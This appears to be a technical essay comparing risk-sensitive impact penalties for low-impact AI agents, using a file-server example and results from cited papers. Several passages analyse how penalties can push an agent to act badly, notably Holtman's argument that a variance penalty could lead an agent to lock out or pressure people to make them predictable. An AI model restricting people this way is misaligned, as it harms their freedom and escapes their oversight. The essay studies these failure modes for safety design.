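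The agent tests each plan 100 times. Any given plan has a 37% chance of getting through its trials without a disaster, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 99%. A plan that does so appears to score 12, and the agent chooses it over the archive. The trials were a fair test of each plan separately, but the agent picked a plan because its trials went well, and so picked one whose risk the trials had understated. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse as the agent compares more plans.

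Testing the winner again with fresh trials would catch the problem 63% of the time. The agent can also allow for some risk of disaster even after a clean record. If it starts by treating every probability of disaster as equally likely, its average estimate after 100 clean trials is 1/102, which implies an expected impact of 9.8 hours. The plan then scores 2.2, very close to its true score, and the agent archives. However, the same starting assumption would give any untried command a 50% chance of disaster, so a designer would want a better-informed one.

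### Tiny probabilities of vast impact

Without a cap, penalising the average can instead make the agent too cautious. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 10⁻¹² to a theory in which moving old files sets off a chain of failures that takes 10¹⁵ hours to repair, more than a century of work for the whole world. This adds 1,000 hours to the expected impact of the archive and lowers its score from 8 to −992, so the agent does nothing.

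If doing nothing were not an option, the far-fetched theory would still determine the agent's choice. Suppose the theory gives deletion a 0.9 × 10⁻¹² chance of causing the collapse, slightly lower than the chance for archiving. The difference is worth 100 hours, far more than anything else at stake on the server. An agent in this position has reason to spend its effort on making tiny probabilities slightly smaller.

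The expected impact is finite only if impacts grow more slowly than their probabilities shrink. Suppose an action's possible outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If their impacts are 1.5, 1.5², 1.5³ and so on, each term in the average is three-quarters of the one before, and the total is 3. If their impacts are 2, 4, 8 and so on, every term equals 1 and the total grows without limit. When two actions both have infinite expected impact, the penalty cannot rank them.

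The risk may appear only late in development, because a simple agent never considers such theories. A more capable agent, with a wider range of hypotheses, might freeze or behave strangely even though its penalty worked well in every earlier test.

A cap removes the problem, and if it is high enough, ordinary disasters still count in full. With a cap of a million hours, deletion still has an expected impact of 1, while the theory of global collapse adds at most one millionth of an hour. To set the cap, the designer has to know roughly how bad a realistic accident could be, which is feasible for a server but much harder for an agent with wide powers.

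Turner argues that AUP's limits protect it from Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens harm so great that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the sum. An AUP agent can always do nothing without penalty, so no threat can make its best plan score worse than doing nothing.

A threat could still make the agent do nothing. The penalty has a maximum before it is divided by the reference impact, but the reference impact can be very small. If making a paperclip has a measured impact of 10⁻⁹, the largest penalty is around a billion units, and a one-in-a-million chance of it adds about 1,000 to the expected penalty, while the task utility is at most 1. Turner acknowledges that small denominators in a utility function are generally bad but thinks this one is fine. The agent also keeps using the smallest non-zero reference impact it has calculated, so one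 unusually low estimate raises every later penalty.

### The case for the average

The formal case begins with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the theorem's four axioms in terms of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Let p, q and r be any three lotteries.

- Completeness: one either prefers p to q, prefers q to p, or is indifferent.
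- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing q and r with the same lottery p, in the same proportions, does not change which of q and r one prefers.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and r in preference, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if each outcome o can be given a utility u(o) such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, Σ p(o)u(o). The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

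The argument for using the average relies mainly on independence. Suppose there is an even chance that someone will cancel the request before the agent acts. If deleting is better than archiving when the request goes ahead, it should remain better under this uncertainty, since a cancelled request ends the same way whichever plan the agent had made. Averaging preserves this order, since the scores of 11 and 8 become 5.5 and 4.

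An agent that penalises expected impact fits the theorem, with task value minus λ times the hours of repair as its utility. But the theorem guarantees only that some scale exists on which averaging is right, and that scale need not be hours. It also doesn't support an agent that averages outcomes before comparing them with the baseline, since such an agent may refuse free information, as in the valve example.

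One can also reject the axioms of expected utility theory. On any scale, expected utility gives the same value to cutting the chance of disaster from 0.001 to 0 as to cutting it from 0.501 to 0.5, but many people would pay more for the certainty. *Risk imposition by artificial agents* points out that the standard approach to designing agents implies that they pursue their goals in a risk-neutral way, and that it is controversial whether rationality requires this. People are often risk averse, which does not always seem irrational or immoral, and an agent that acts as the moral proxy of individual people should arguably copy their considered judgements.

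A designer might instead treat the loss of live data as infinitely bad. Shakerinava and colleagues show that this breaks continuity, because no mixture containing the infinitely bad outcome can be as good as a safe one. The agent then needs two numbers: the probability of catastrophe, which it minimises first, and the ordinary reward, which it uses only to break ties. On the server it would rule out deletion and choose the archive. But if it thought the archive had even a 10⁻¹² chance of losing live data, and doing nothing had none, it would do nothing, however valuable the archive was.

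Averages also stay consistent over time. Suppose a scan flags 1% of directories as suspicious, a tenth of the flagged ones lead to live data, and none of the others do. Before the scan, the expected impact of deleting a directory is 1. Afterwards it is 100 if the directory is flagged and 0 if it isn't, which still averages to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. The agent can therefore make a plan and expect to keep to it. If it scans first, archives the flagged directories and deletes the rest, it scores 0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × 8 = 11.96, against 11 for deleting blindly. So although an agent that uses the average is indifferent to risk as such, it will run the scan whenever scanning lowers its score by less than 0.96.

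Turner proves a similar result for AUP. As long as the unit of impact stays constant, the penalty the agent now assigns to a plan equals the penalty it expects to have incurred after carrying it out. The proof relies on the agent never expecting its beliefs to move in any particular direction.

Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom of memorylessness, which requires that past events not change preferences about the future, unless an event makes the future irrelevant. When utility is a single number, as it ordinarily is, the utility of a sequence of events is then the reward for the first event plus a multiple of the utility of the rest. The agent can therefore plan from its present state without using its history. They also see an advantage in the way expected utility separates what is rewarded from how the environment works, which helps when nobody fully understands the environment.

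The average is also the easiest aggregation rule to learn. The agent subtracts λ times the observed impact from its reward after each action, and any standard learning algorithm will then estimate the average without a model of the whole distribution of impacts. A tail average is harder to learn because it depends on the shape of the distribution's worst part.

Even so, an agent may estimate a rare loss badly. Many algorithms move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. With a fraction of 0.1, one 1,000-hour disaster raises the estimate from 0 to 100, and the agent starts archiving. The estimate takes 31 deletions without a loss to fall below 4, where the agent prefers deletion again. The estimate is therefore far too low most of the time and far too high after an accident, although its long-run average is correct.

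### Putting the caution into the impact scale

Defenders of expected impact can say that the server example used the wrong scale. If a 1,000-hour disaster is more than 500 times as bad as a two-hour repair, the scale should reflect this, and the agent can still use the average. Squaring the hours is one way to do this. With λ at 1, archiving has a penalty of 2² = 4 and scores 10 − 4 = 6. Deleting has an expected penalty of 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000 and scores 12 − 1,000 = −988. Reinstalling scores 13 − 2,500 = −2,487, so the agent archives.

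The archive scores highest for any λ between about 0.002 and 2.5, so λ does not need to be chosen precisely. The exponent can also be much smaller than 2. An exponent of 1.25 on the hours is enough, giving the archive a score of 7.6 and deletion 6.4.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between applying a function to the average outcome, to each complete outcome before averaging, and to each step before adding up. All three lead to the same choice if the function is linear, but they can lead to different choices if it is not. The last row of this table assumes that the damage arrives one hour at a time.

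| Where the agent squares | Penalty for archiving | Penalty for deleting | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The average impact | 2² = 4 | 1² = 1 | Delete |
| Each complete outcome | 2² = 4 | 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000 | Archive |
| Each one-hour step | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.001 × (1 + 1 + …) = 1 | Delete |

Squaring the average impact doesn't help here, because the two averages stay in the same order. Squaring the impact of each step lets an agent lower its penalty by spreading the damage over many small steps. The penalty makes the agent more cautious about unlikely, high-impact outcomes only if the total impact of each complete outcome is squared before averaging.

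Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem may need several of these at once. In their example, a company's three employees handle toxic substances. A dose above about 25 in one day causes acute harm, and a total above about 400 in a 30-day month causes a different kind of harm. The most skilled employee receives about 17.5 a day from the most toxic task, which is safe each day but adds up to 525 in a month. If the next most skilled employee takes a turn, that employee receives about 28 in a day, which is above the daily threshold. A penalty on daily doses alone would miss the harm from the monthly total, and a penalty on monthly totals alone could miss the acute harm.

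Squaring the total requires more computation because the penalty for new damage depends on past damage. If an agent has already caused 5 hours of damage, another 3 hours raise the squared total from 25 to 64, an increase of 39. Without the earlier damage, the same 3 hours would add 9. The agent must therefore keep a running total, as Mertens and colleagues note. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that, in tasks with a fixed end, an agent with such a total can minimise the expected value of any power, from 1 upwards, of its deviation from a target. For discounted tasks without an end, the result covers only the first power, so it excludes squares.

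Squaring the hours also makes one 1,000-hour accident count as much as a million separate one-hour accidents, which would take a thousand times as long to repair. It changes the penalty for impacts that are certain, too. A planned migration worth 200 that causes 20 hours of work would score 180 on the plain scale and −200 on the squared one, so the agent would refuse it despite the lack of risk. Expected utility cannot separate a dislike of large impacts from a dislike of uncertain ones, because both come from the shape of the same penalty curve.

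Squaring also gives far-fetched theories more influence over the penalty. In the series where probabilities halve and impacts grow by half, the plain average was 3. The squared impacts grow by a factor of 2.25 at each step, faster than the probabilities shrink, so their average is infinite. Capping impacts before squaring them can limit this effect. With a cap of 10,000 hours, the 10⁻¹² chance of global collapse adds only 0.0001 to the penalty, and deletion still scores −988. No choice of scale helps with a disaster that never appears in the trials, since the square of an impact recorded as 0 is still 0.

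### Experiments with non-linear penalties

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, tested several non-linear ways for an agent to balance its task against its impact, all based on priority orderings. In one version, the agent first brings its impact score up to a set threshold and then does as well as it can on the task. They found a problem with noisy estimates. This could happen because a small error near a threshold can reverse the agent's choice, whereas under a weighted sum it shifts the score only slightly.

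*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) compared this threshold with smooth curves in four small simulated worlds. In the first, the agent delivers bottles along a corridor. If it carries two at once, it has a 10% chance on each tile of dropping one, and a dropped bottle breaks. In the second, it can reach its goal quickly by leaving doors open. The third is based on the puzzle game Sokoban, and the agent may push a box into a corner and be unable to retrieve it. The fourth has bottles that don't break. A score hidden from the agent deducts points for damage left at the end.

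One curve squares the impact penalty. Another makes losses grow exponentially, with a penalty of eˣ − 1 for an impact of size x, and makes gains grow only logarithmically. After 5,000 training episodes, the agents achieved these average hidden scores.

| World | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, impact × 100 | Squared | Exponential | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 25.9 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
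| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −4.0 | 40.0 | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

With the original weights, the threshold and the exponential curve did much better than the weighted sum in two worlds, and the threshold also did clearly better in Sokoban. But the weighted sum did as well as the threshold once Smith and colleagues multiplied the impact penalty by 100. A larger λ was enough in these worlds, presumably because the careful plan also had the lower expected impact. On the server, the careful plan has the higher expected impact.

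The non-linear agents had some advantages during training. With breakable bottles, the exponential agent averaged 6.5 over the training episodes, against 1.8 for the threshold agent and 1.5 for the weighted sum. The threshold agent sometimes stalled with two bottles in hand because it could not put one down and would not risk moving on. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person for help when its non-linear rule rejects the action a weighted sum would have chosen and leaves no other workable plan.

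The squared penalty did no better than the weighted sum. Smith and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their formula, which assumes that the impact score is never positive, and these worlds, where the score measures *changes* in damage and is positive after a repair. Squaring turns that positive number into a penalty, as if the repair were further damage. Squaring probably also hurt by shrinking small numbers. The agents squared their learned averages, so an average of a tenth of a broken bottle becomes a hundredth.

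The experiments applied all the curves to learned averages, so they do not test the reply that caution belongs in the impact scale. Testing it would require applying the curve to each complete outcome. The accidents in these worlds are also common and limited in size, so the results are weak evidence about a one-in-a-thousand disaster. The exponential curve would be hard to use on the server because Smith and colleagues designed it for inputs mostly between −3 and 3, and a guaranteed impact of 50 hours would receive a penalty of about 5 × 10²¹.

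More recent work leaves much the same gap. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports simulations in which a stronger penalty for risk reduced the average harm and slightly reduced the benefit. Because the paper measures harm as an average, a reader cannot tell whether the agent avoided a few large harms or many small ones.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider only side effects that are "undesirable, but not catastrophic or prohibitive". In their example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, and the owner may well accept some dirt if the clean route takes ten times as long. The average impact is a reasonable penalty for damage of this kind. But it is hard to know in advance that an agent's mistakes will stay within that range, and Saisubramanian and colleagues consider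 it practically impossible to identify every side effect at design time.

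## Penalising the variance of the impact

Investors also weigh a gain against the risk that comes with it, and Naiff and Goel suggest that designers of low-impact agents borrow from the economics of risk and return. The classic tool there is mean-variance analysis, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952 and which describes an investment by its average return and the variance of that return. Applied to impact, the idea gives three possible penalties:

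- Variance alone: Var(I)
- Mean plus variance: E[I] + c × Var(I)
- Mean plus standard deviation: E[I] + c × SD(I), where SD(I) is the square root of the variance

The number c sets the weight of the spread relative to the average, and is 1 here unless stated otherwise. For deletion, the average squared impact is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000 and the square of the average is 1. The variance is therefore 999, and the standard deviation is about 31.6. The impacts of the other three options are certain, so they have no spread.

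| Option | Variance alone | Mean plus variance | Mean plus standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Delete | 12 − 999 = −987 | 12 − 1,000 = −988 | 12 − 32.6 = −20.6 |
| Reinstall | 13 − 0 = 13 | 13 − 50 = −37 | 13 − 50 = −37 |

An agent that penalises only the variance reinstalls the server. With either of the other two penalties it archives, which no penalty weight could make it do when it penalised only the average. A small c is enough, since archiving beats deletion once c exceeds about 0.003 for the variance or 0.095 for the standard deviation.

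The variance is in squared hours, so the right c depends on the unit. If the designer switches to minutes and divides λ by 60 to compensate, the penalty for the average stays the same but the penalty for the variance becomes 60 times larger. Using the standard deviation instead avoids this problem because it has the same unit as the impact.

### Certain harm has no variance

An agent that penalises variance alone would still reinstall the server if other people lost 50,000 hours as a result, as long as it was sure of the figure. Raising λ does not help, because the variance is zero and λ only multiplies it.

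Checking first can make this agent more destructive. Without the option to reinstall, the agent archives while it is unsure what the directory contains. If it looks inside first and finds live data, the loss of 1,000 hours becomes certain, the variance drops to 0, and deletion scores 12, so the agent deletes the data. A penalty on variance therefore has to be added to a penalty on the average impact.

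### Rare disasters and ordinary noise

An action with an even chance of an impact of 0 or about 63 hours has the same variance as deletion, although its worst outcome is 63 hours and deletion's is 1,000. If the penalty is the mean plus the variance, this action's penalty is about 1,031, slightly more than deletion's 1,000. If the penalty is the mean plus the standard deviation, it is 63, almost twice deletion's 32.6.

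The variance of a rare disaster is roughly its probability times the square of its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 hours, a one-in-100,000 chance of 10,000 hours and a one-in-ten-million chance of 100,000 hours all have a variance of about 1,000. Mean plus variance gives all three a penalty of about 1,000. Mean plus standard deviation gives the largest disaster the lowest penalty, 31.6 against 32.6 for the smallest, because the standard deviations are almost equal and the largest disaster's mean is only 0.01. Variance also doesn't distinguish between unusually large and unusually small impacts. An action that almost always has an impact of 1,000 hours but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of no impact has a variance of 999, the same as an action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 1,000-hour impact.

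Measured results also show a difference between how much outcomes vary and how bad they are. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to maximise average reward minus β times an estimate of its variance. One agent adjusted the heaters in a simulated production line for superconducting wire. The simulation was fitted to 58,240 real sensor readings, and the reward depended on how much current the wire could carry.

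| β | Average current (amperes) | Standard deviation of total reward | Average reward in the worst tenth of runs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 339.7 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

A β of 0.01 cut the standard deviation by 63% and lowered the average current by 6%. But a β of 0.001 cut the standard deviation by a quarter without improving the worst tenth of runs, and the worst tenth did best with a β of 1, where the spread was much wider than at 0.01. The differences in the last column are small, but the simulated noise was bell-shaped, with no rare disasters, so this should have been an easy case for a variance penalty.

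These penalties are also unreliable when the trials miss the disaster. If no trial deletion goes wrong, the measured average and variance are both 0, and deletion scores 12 under all three. The learning algorithm in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, by Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), uses measured variance when it explores for reward, but it uses cost bounds that do not depend on variance to decide which actions might be safe. That division seems right, since a low measured variance may only mean that the accident has not happened yet.

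### An improvement can raise the penalty

Reinstalling the server always takes 50 hours. Suppose somebody sets up an automatic backup that works half the time and, when it works, saves all 50 hours. The backup never makes the result worse, and half the time makes it better. The average falls to 25 hours, but the variance rises from 0 to 25² = 625, so the mean plus the variance rises from 50 to 650. An agent penalised by this sum would gain 600 points by disabling the backup.

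The mean plus the standard deviation is 25 + 25 = 50 here, so the agent is merely indifferent to the backup. But if the backup works only one time in ten, the mean is 45 and the standard deviation is 15, so adding the backup raises the penalty from 50 to 60.

A smaller c moves the fault to larger harms, where the stakes are highest, but doesn't remove it. With mean plus variance, a c of 0.004 is still enough to make the agent archive, and the backup for the reinstallation lowers the penalty as it should. But if a harm of more than 250 hours is otherwise certain, adding a small chance of escape raises the penalty when it should lower it.

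Economists have known that penalising variance can favour the worse gamble since the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch pointed it out in 1969. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) illustrates his argument with two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays 25 or −5 with equal chance, and ticket B pays 45 or −5 with equal chance, so everybody should prefer B. A has a mean of 10 and a variance of 225, while B has a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. Someone who subtracts 0.025 times the variance from the mean therefore gives both tickets a score of 4.375, and with any larger multiple, that person prefers A. Borch concluded that nobody should apply mean-variance analysis in practice. Johnstone and Lindley think he went too far, because his tickets show only that one cannot be indifferent between *all* gambles with those means and variances.

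Tuning c cannot remove the fault completely. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that, for a broad class of gambles, the average is the only summary that satisfies "never worse" and adds up when independent gambles are combined. Mean plus variance adds up in this way but is not the average, so it must violate "never worse" for some gambles.

One fix is to add the square of the mean to the variance. The sum is the average squared impact, E[I²], which is the squared scale from the discussion of expected impact. A certain 50 hours of repair then gets a penalty of 2,500 and an even chance of 50 or 0 gets 1,250, so the certain damage is correctly penalised more. Johnstone and Lindley describe a related reply to Borch, made by Baron in 1977, that choosing by mean and variance alone implies a quadratic utility function. This is awkward for money, because a quadratic utility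 that bends downwards eventually falls as money increases. Squared hours of repair avoid this problem because impact starts at 0 and the penalty keeps growing with it.

Maccheroni and colleagues proposed another fix in 2009, which *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) examines. In effect, it ignores the part of a good outcome that would raise the penalty. With c at 1, it treats an even chance of 50 or 0 as an even chance of 50 or 49, which gives a penalty of 49.75, just below the 50 for certain harm. Deletion still has a penalty of about 750, so the agent archives. But an even chance of 50 or 30 also has a penalty of 49.75, so the agent has no reason to prefer a backup that saves everything to one that saves 20 hours. Some tail-based measures also avoid penalising improvements.

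### What the agent gains by reducing the spread

An agent can lower a penalty on spread by making the world easier to predict. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, considers an agent that runs a car factory and is penalised if the standard deviation of its expected production is too high. He argues that the penalty encourages the agent to gather information and discourages risky investments that raise average production. It also gives the agent a reason to pressure the people around it to be more predictable.

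The server example shows the first effect. The scan for suspicious directories raises the average score to 11.96, which made it worth 0.96 to an agent that penalises the average impact. Without the scan, an agent that penalises the mean plus the variance would archive and score 8, so the scan is worth almost 4 to it. In the valve example, by contrast, looking could leave the agent worse off.

The same arithmetic can give the agent a reason to restrict what people do. Say a colleague loses 4 hours to the archive if she needs the old files this week and none if she doesn't, with equal chance. The average is 2 and the variance is 4, so the penalty, their sum, is 6. If the agent can lock her out and give her a fixed substitute that takes exactly 3 hours of her time, the penalty is 3. It therefore locks her out, although this raises the average harm from 2 hours to 3.

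Holtman notes that this kind of pressure is not new, since road engineers also use open and subtle signals to make drivers more predictable. But he sees a risk that an agent will apply enough pressure to be incompatible with human freedom or dignity. In his design, people can change the agent's goals through a special terminal, and the agent doesn't pressure them over how they use it, so they could use it to weaken the penalty. They would have to notice the pressure first, though, and an agent that drops a colleague's request because her requests vary too much may just look unhelpful. Holtman did not test the argument, but it assumes only that the agent can influence people and that the penalty counts the spread they cause.

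### Spread from chance and spread from disagreement

The variance mixes two kinds of uncertainty. For an agent with several world models m and a probability for each, it splits exactly into two parts:

Var(I) = average over m of Var(I | m) + variance over m of E[I | m]

The first part of the variance comes from the chance that remains within each model, and the second from disagreement between the models' averages. Three agents can each face a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing 1,000 hours for different reasons, and all three will have the same total variance of 999 squared hours.

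| What the agent believes about deletion | Chance | Disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| It goes wrong at random one time in a thousand | 999 | 0 |
| 99%: it is harmless. 1%: it goes wrong one time in ten | 900 | 99 |
| 99.9%: the directory is a cache. 0.1%: it leads to live data | 0 | 999 |

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, a 2025 paper on how agents choose which experiences to learn from, makes a similar split between disagreement and noise, and notes that learning can reduce only the disagreement. This is the main argument for penalising disagreement separately. In the last row, the agent can remove the whole penalty by looking inside the directory, whereas in the first row it can only avoid the action. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that total variance is misleading where some situations are noisier than others, because it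 stays high in a noisy situation even when the agent understands that situation well.

The split depends on what the agent counts as a model. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that disagreement is a separate term if the agent will eventually rely on one model from the set. If the agent commits to the average of all the models instead, the disagreement becomes part of the combined model's uncertainty. An agent that merges its models before computing the penalty would therefore record a disagreement of 0 in every row.

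Penalising disagreement is reasonable when the agent can check or ask before it acts, and when its models learned separately enough to diverge in unfamiliar situations. *UNIQ* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from a fixed record of past experience, reports that such models tend to agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere. The size of the disagreement also varies from task to task, according to the paper, so a penalty weight that suits one task may not suit another. Disagreement is a poor measure of harm, though, because it is 0 if every model predicts 1,000 hours and rises if one of them predicts 0 instead. A designer worried about the most alarming prediction could penalise the worst case across models instead.

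A penalty on disagreement also does little to reduce variation caused by chance. On the wire production line, where nearly all the variation was noise, Panda and colleagues tried an estimate based on disagreement between ten copies of the agent's value table. With β at 0.01, the standard deviation of the reward rose from 4.48 to 5.55.

Caution about disagreement can also distort an agent's estimates. In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained agents to decide how long simulated buses should wait at stops. Each agent had ten critics, networks that predict future reward. Training the critics towards the lowest of the ten predictions, which amounts to the average minus a deduction for disagreement, left their predictions 673 too low. Training them towards the average left an error of 16 and improved the reward in all three runs.

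### A penalty on disagreement in safe reinforcement learning

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) applies the idea to safety costs. The agent trains five critics to predict the future cost of each action. The critics start from different random settings, and each randomly skips about a fifth of the training samples. The agent controls the average cost in the usual way and adds a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the five predictions. Hou and colleagues derive this penalty from a 1900 formula for pricing options, and the constant of proportionality is about 0.002 at their default settings. After training, the agent acts without the critics.

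They compared this agent with six others on five simulated tasks, training each five times per task, for 175 runs. The safety cost combined a small penalty for forceful movements with an occasional spike. On a task called Push1, the agent earned an average return of 0.72, against 0.41 for the best of the others, and its average cost in the worst 5% of test episodes was 0.198, against 0.282 for the next lowest. On Hopper, a locomotion task, its worst-5% cost was 0.013, against 0.099 for an agent that limited only the average cost, but its return was much lower, at 773 against 3,498. No competitor had both a higher return and a lower worst-5% cost on any task. However, each run had 20 test episodes, so the "worst 5%" is a single episode.

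It is hard to tell how much the disagreement penalty contributed. In shorter runs without it, worst-case costs did not rise consistently. The penalty also operates only while the agent is penalising average cost, which on one task, Ant, happened in 0.1% of the logged updates. Hou and colleagues have better evidence that disagreement detects gaps in experience. When they removed one region of the training data, disagreement identified that region more accurately than when they removed the same amount of data elsewhere, by 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

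They also state that agreement does not show that an action is safe, since all the critics may make the same mistake. If five critics all misclassify a Windows junction as an ordinary folder, they would all predict that deleting it is harmless, and the disagreement penalty would be 0.

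## Penalising the worst case

A designer can guard against the worst prediction by penalising the largest possible impact, whatever its probability. With λ at 1, the four options score as follows.

| Option | Task value | Worst-case impact (hours) | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Delete | 12 | 1,000 | −988 |
| Reinstall | 13 | 50 | −37 |

The agent archives for any λ between about 0.06 and 5. It would also archive if the chance of deleting live data were one in a million, so a wrong estimate of that chance does no harm. Unlike a variance penalty, a worst-case penalty never punishes an improvement. The backup that saves a reinstallation half the time leaves the worst case at 50 hours, so the agent is indifferent to it.

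### Two failures of the literal worst case

A worst-case penalty depends on which outcomes the agent considers possible. Suppose that every option, including doing nothing, has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a million hours of damage, perhaps because a bug in the storage software could corrupt every disk in the company. The worst case of every option is then a million hours, and the agent could compare it with the baseline in two obvious ways.

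The agent can subtract the worst case of doing nothing from the worst case of each action. Both are a million, so every penalty is 0, however large λ is, and the agent picks the option with the highest task value. It reinstalls the server, because the penalty no longer counts the 50 hours that other people are certain to lose.

Alternatively, the penalty can be the largest difference between any outcome of acting and any outcome of doing nothing. This difference is largest when the action triggers the bug and inaction would not have, so every action has a penalty of a million. Doing nothing has a penalty of 0 by definition, so the agent acts only if λ is below 0.000013. Even then, all three actions have the same penalty, so the agent reinstalls, which repeats the first failure.

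The agent could avoid both failures by matching outcomes, so that the bug occurs with the action if and only if it occurs without the action. The worst differences would then be 2, 1,000 and 50 hours, and the agent would archive. But to match outcomes this way, the agent must be certain that moving files cannot trigger the bug, and an agent that considers one-in-a-trillion events will rarely be certain of that.

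Learning agents that maximise their worst possible return go back at least to Matthias Heger's 1994 work. Chris Gaskett tested this extreme pessimism in 2003 and found that it did more harm than good, so a usable worst-case rule has to exclude some possible outcomes.

### The worst plausible world model

A designer can discard outcomes according to their probability, which leads to limited versions of the worst case such as the tail average. The main alternative is to discard world models. The agent averages over chance within each model that it still finds plausible, and takes the worst of those averages:

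ρ(I) = max over plausible models m of E[I | m]

This compromise solved both the valve problem and the hurricane problem, and it also handles the storage bug. If the bug occurs at random, it adds only a millionth of an hour to the average in each model. If the bug is part of a far-fetched theory that the agent assigns a probability of 10⁻¹², the plausible set excludes that theory.

The designer still has to define "plausible". One way is to add models to the set, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a chosen share β. The next table applies this to deletion, for three sets of beliefs that all imply a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing 1,000 hours. Each entry is the penalty in hours.

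| What the agent believes about deletion | β = 0.95 | β = 0.995 | β = 0.9995 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It goes wrong at random one time in a thousand | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99%: it is harmless. 1%: it goes wrong one time in ten | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.9%: the directory is a cache. 0.1%: it leads to live data | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The agent deletes wherever the penalty is below 4 and archives elsewhere. In the first row it deletes at every β, because pessimism about models does not affect known chances. In the other two rows, a low β makes it less cautious than an agent that penalises the plain average, whose penalty would be 1. Even at a β of 0.95, the agent ignores any danger that appears only in models with a combined weight of less than 5%.

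### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give this idea its fullest theoretical treatment. Their agent starts with a countable set of world models, each with a positive prior probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes the world. The models can depend on the whole history of actions and observations, so the agent need not assume that it will ever see the same situation twice. It selects its plausible set with β, as above, and follows the policy π that achieves

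max over π of min over plausible models m of V(π, m)

where V(π, m) is the expected discounted reward of π if m is true. There is no separate penalty for impact. Damage counts only if it lowers the reward in some plausible model, although a designer could subtract λ times the impact from the reward and get the rule used in the table.

Such an agent has little reason to explore, because it gains from information only if even the worst possible answer would leave it better off. Suppose both the cache and the live-data model are in its plausible set, and it can look inside the directory before acting. If it finds a cache, it can delete it and score 12, and if it finds live data, it can archive it and score 8. The worst case of looking is therefore 8, the same as for archiving without looking. The agent will not give up even 0.01 points for the check, whereas an agent that penalised the average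 would give up as much as 0.96 for a scan of suspicious directories.

Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, which may be a human or a policy known to be safe, that can choose actions for it. At each step the agent samples one world model and one mentor model from its beliefs and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. It lets the mentor choose if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is 0, which means that every plan available to it ends in ruin under some plausible model.

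Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls towards 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads always gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

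### The theorem on unprecedented events

The safety result applies to any event E that has not yet happened. With at least the probability below, the agent will never be the first to cause E, meaning that either the mentor causes it first or it never happens.

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model, and c depends on E. The guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, and nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of E.

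The proof uses a twin of the true model that is identical until E happens, after which its reward is 0 forever. Until then, the two predict the same observations, so the twin's probability remains a fixed fraction c of the true model's. The true model's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value. If β is close enough to 1, the twin therefore stays in the plausible set. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent prefers another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of 0, asks the mentor.

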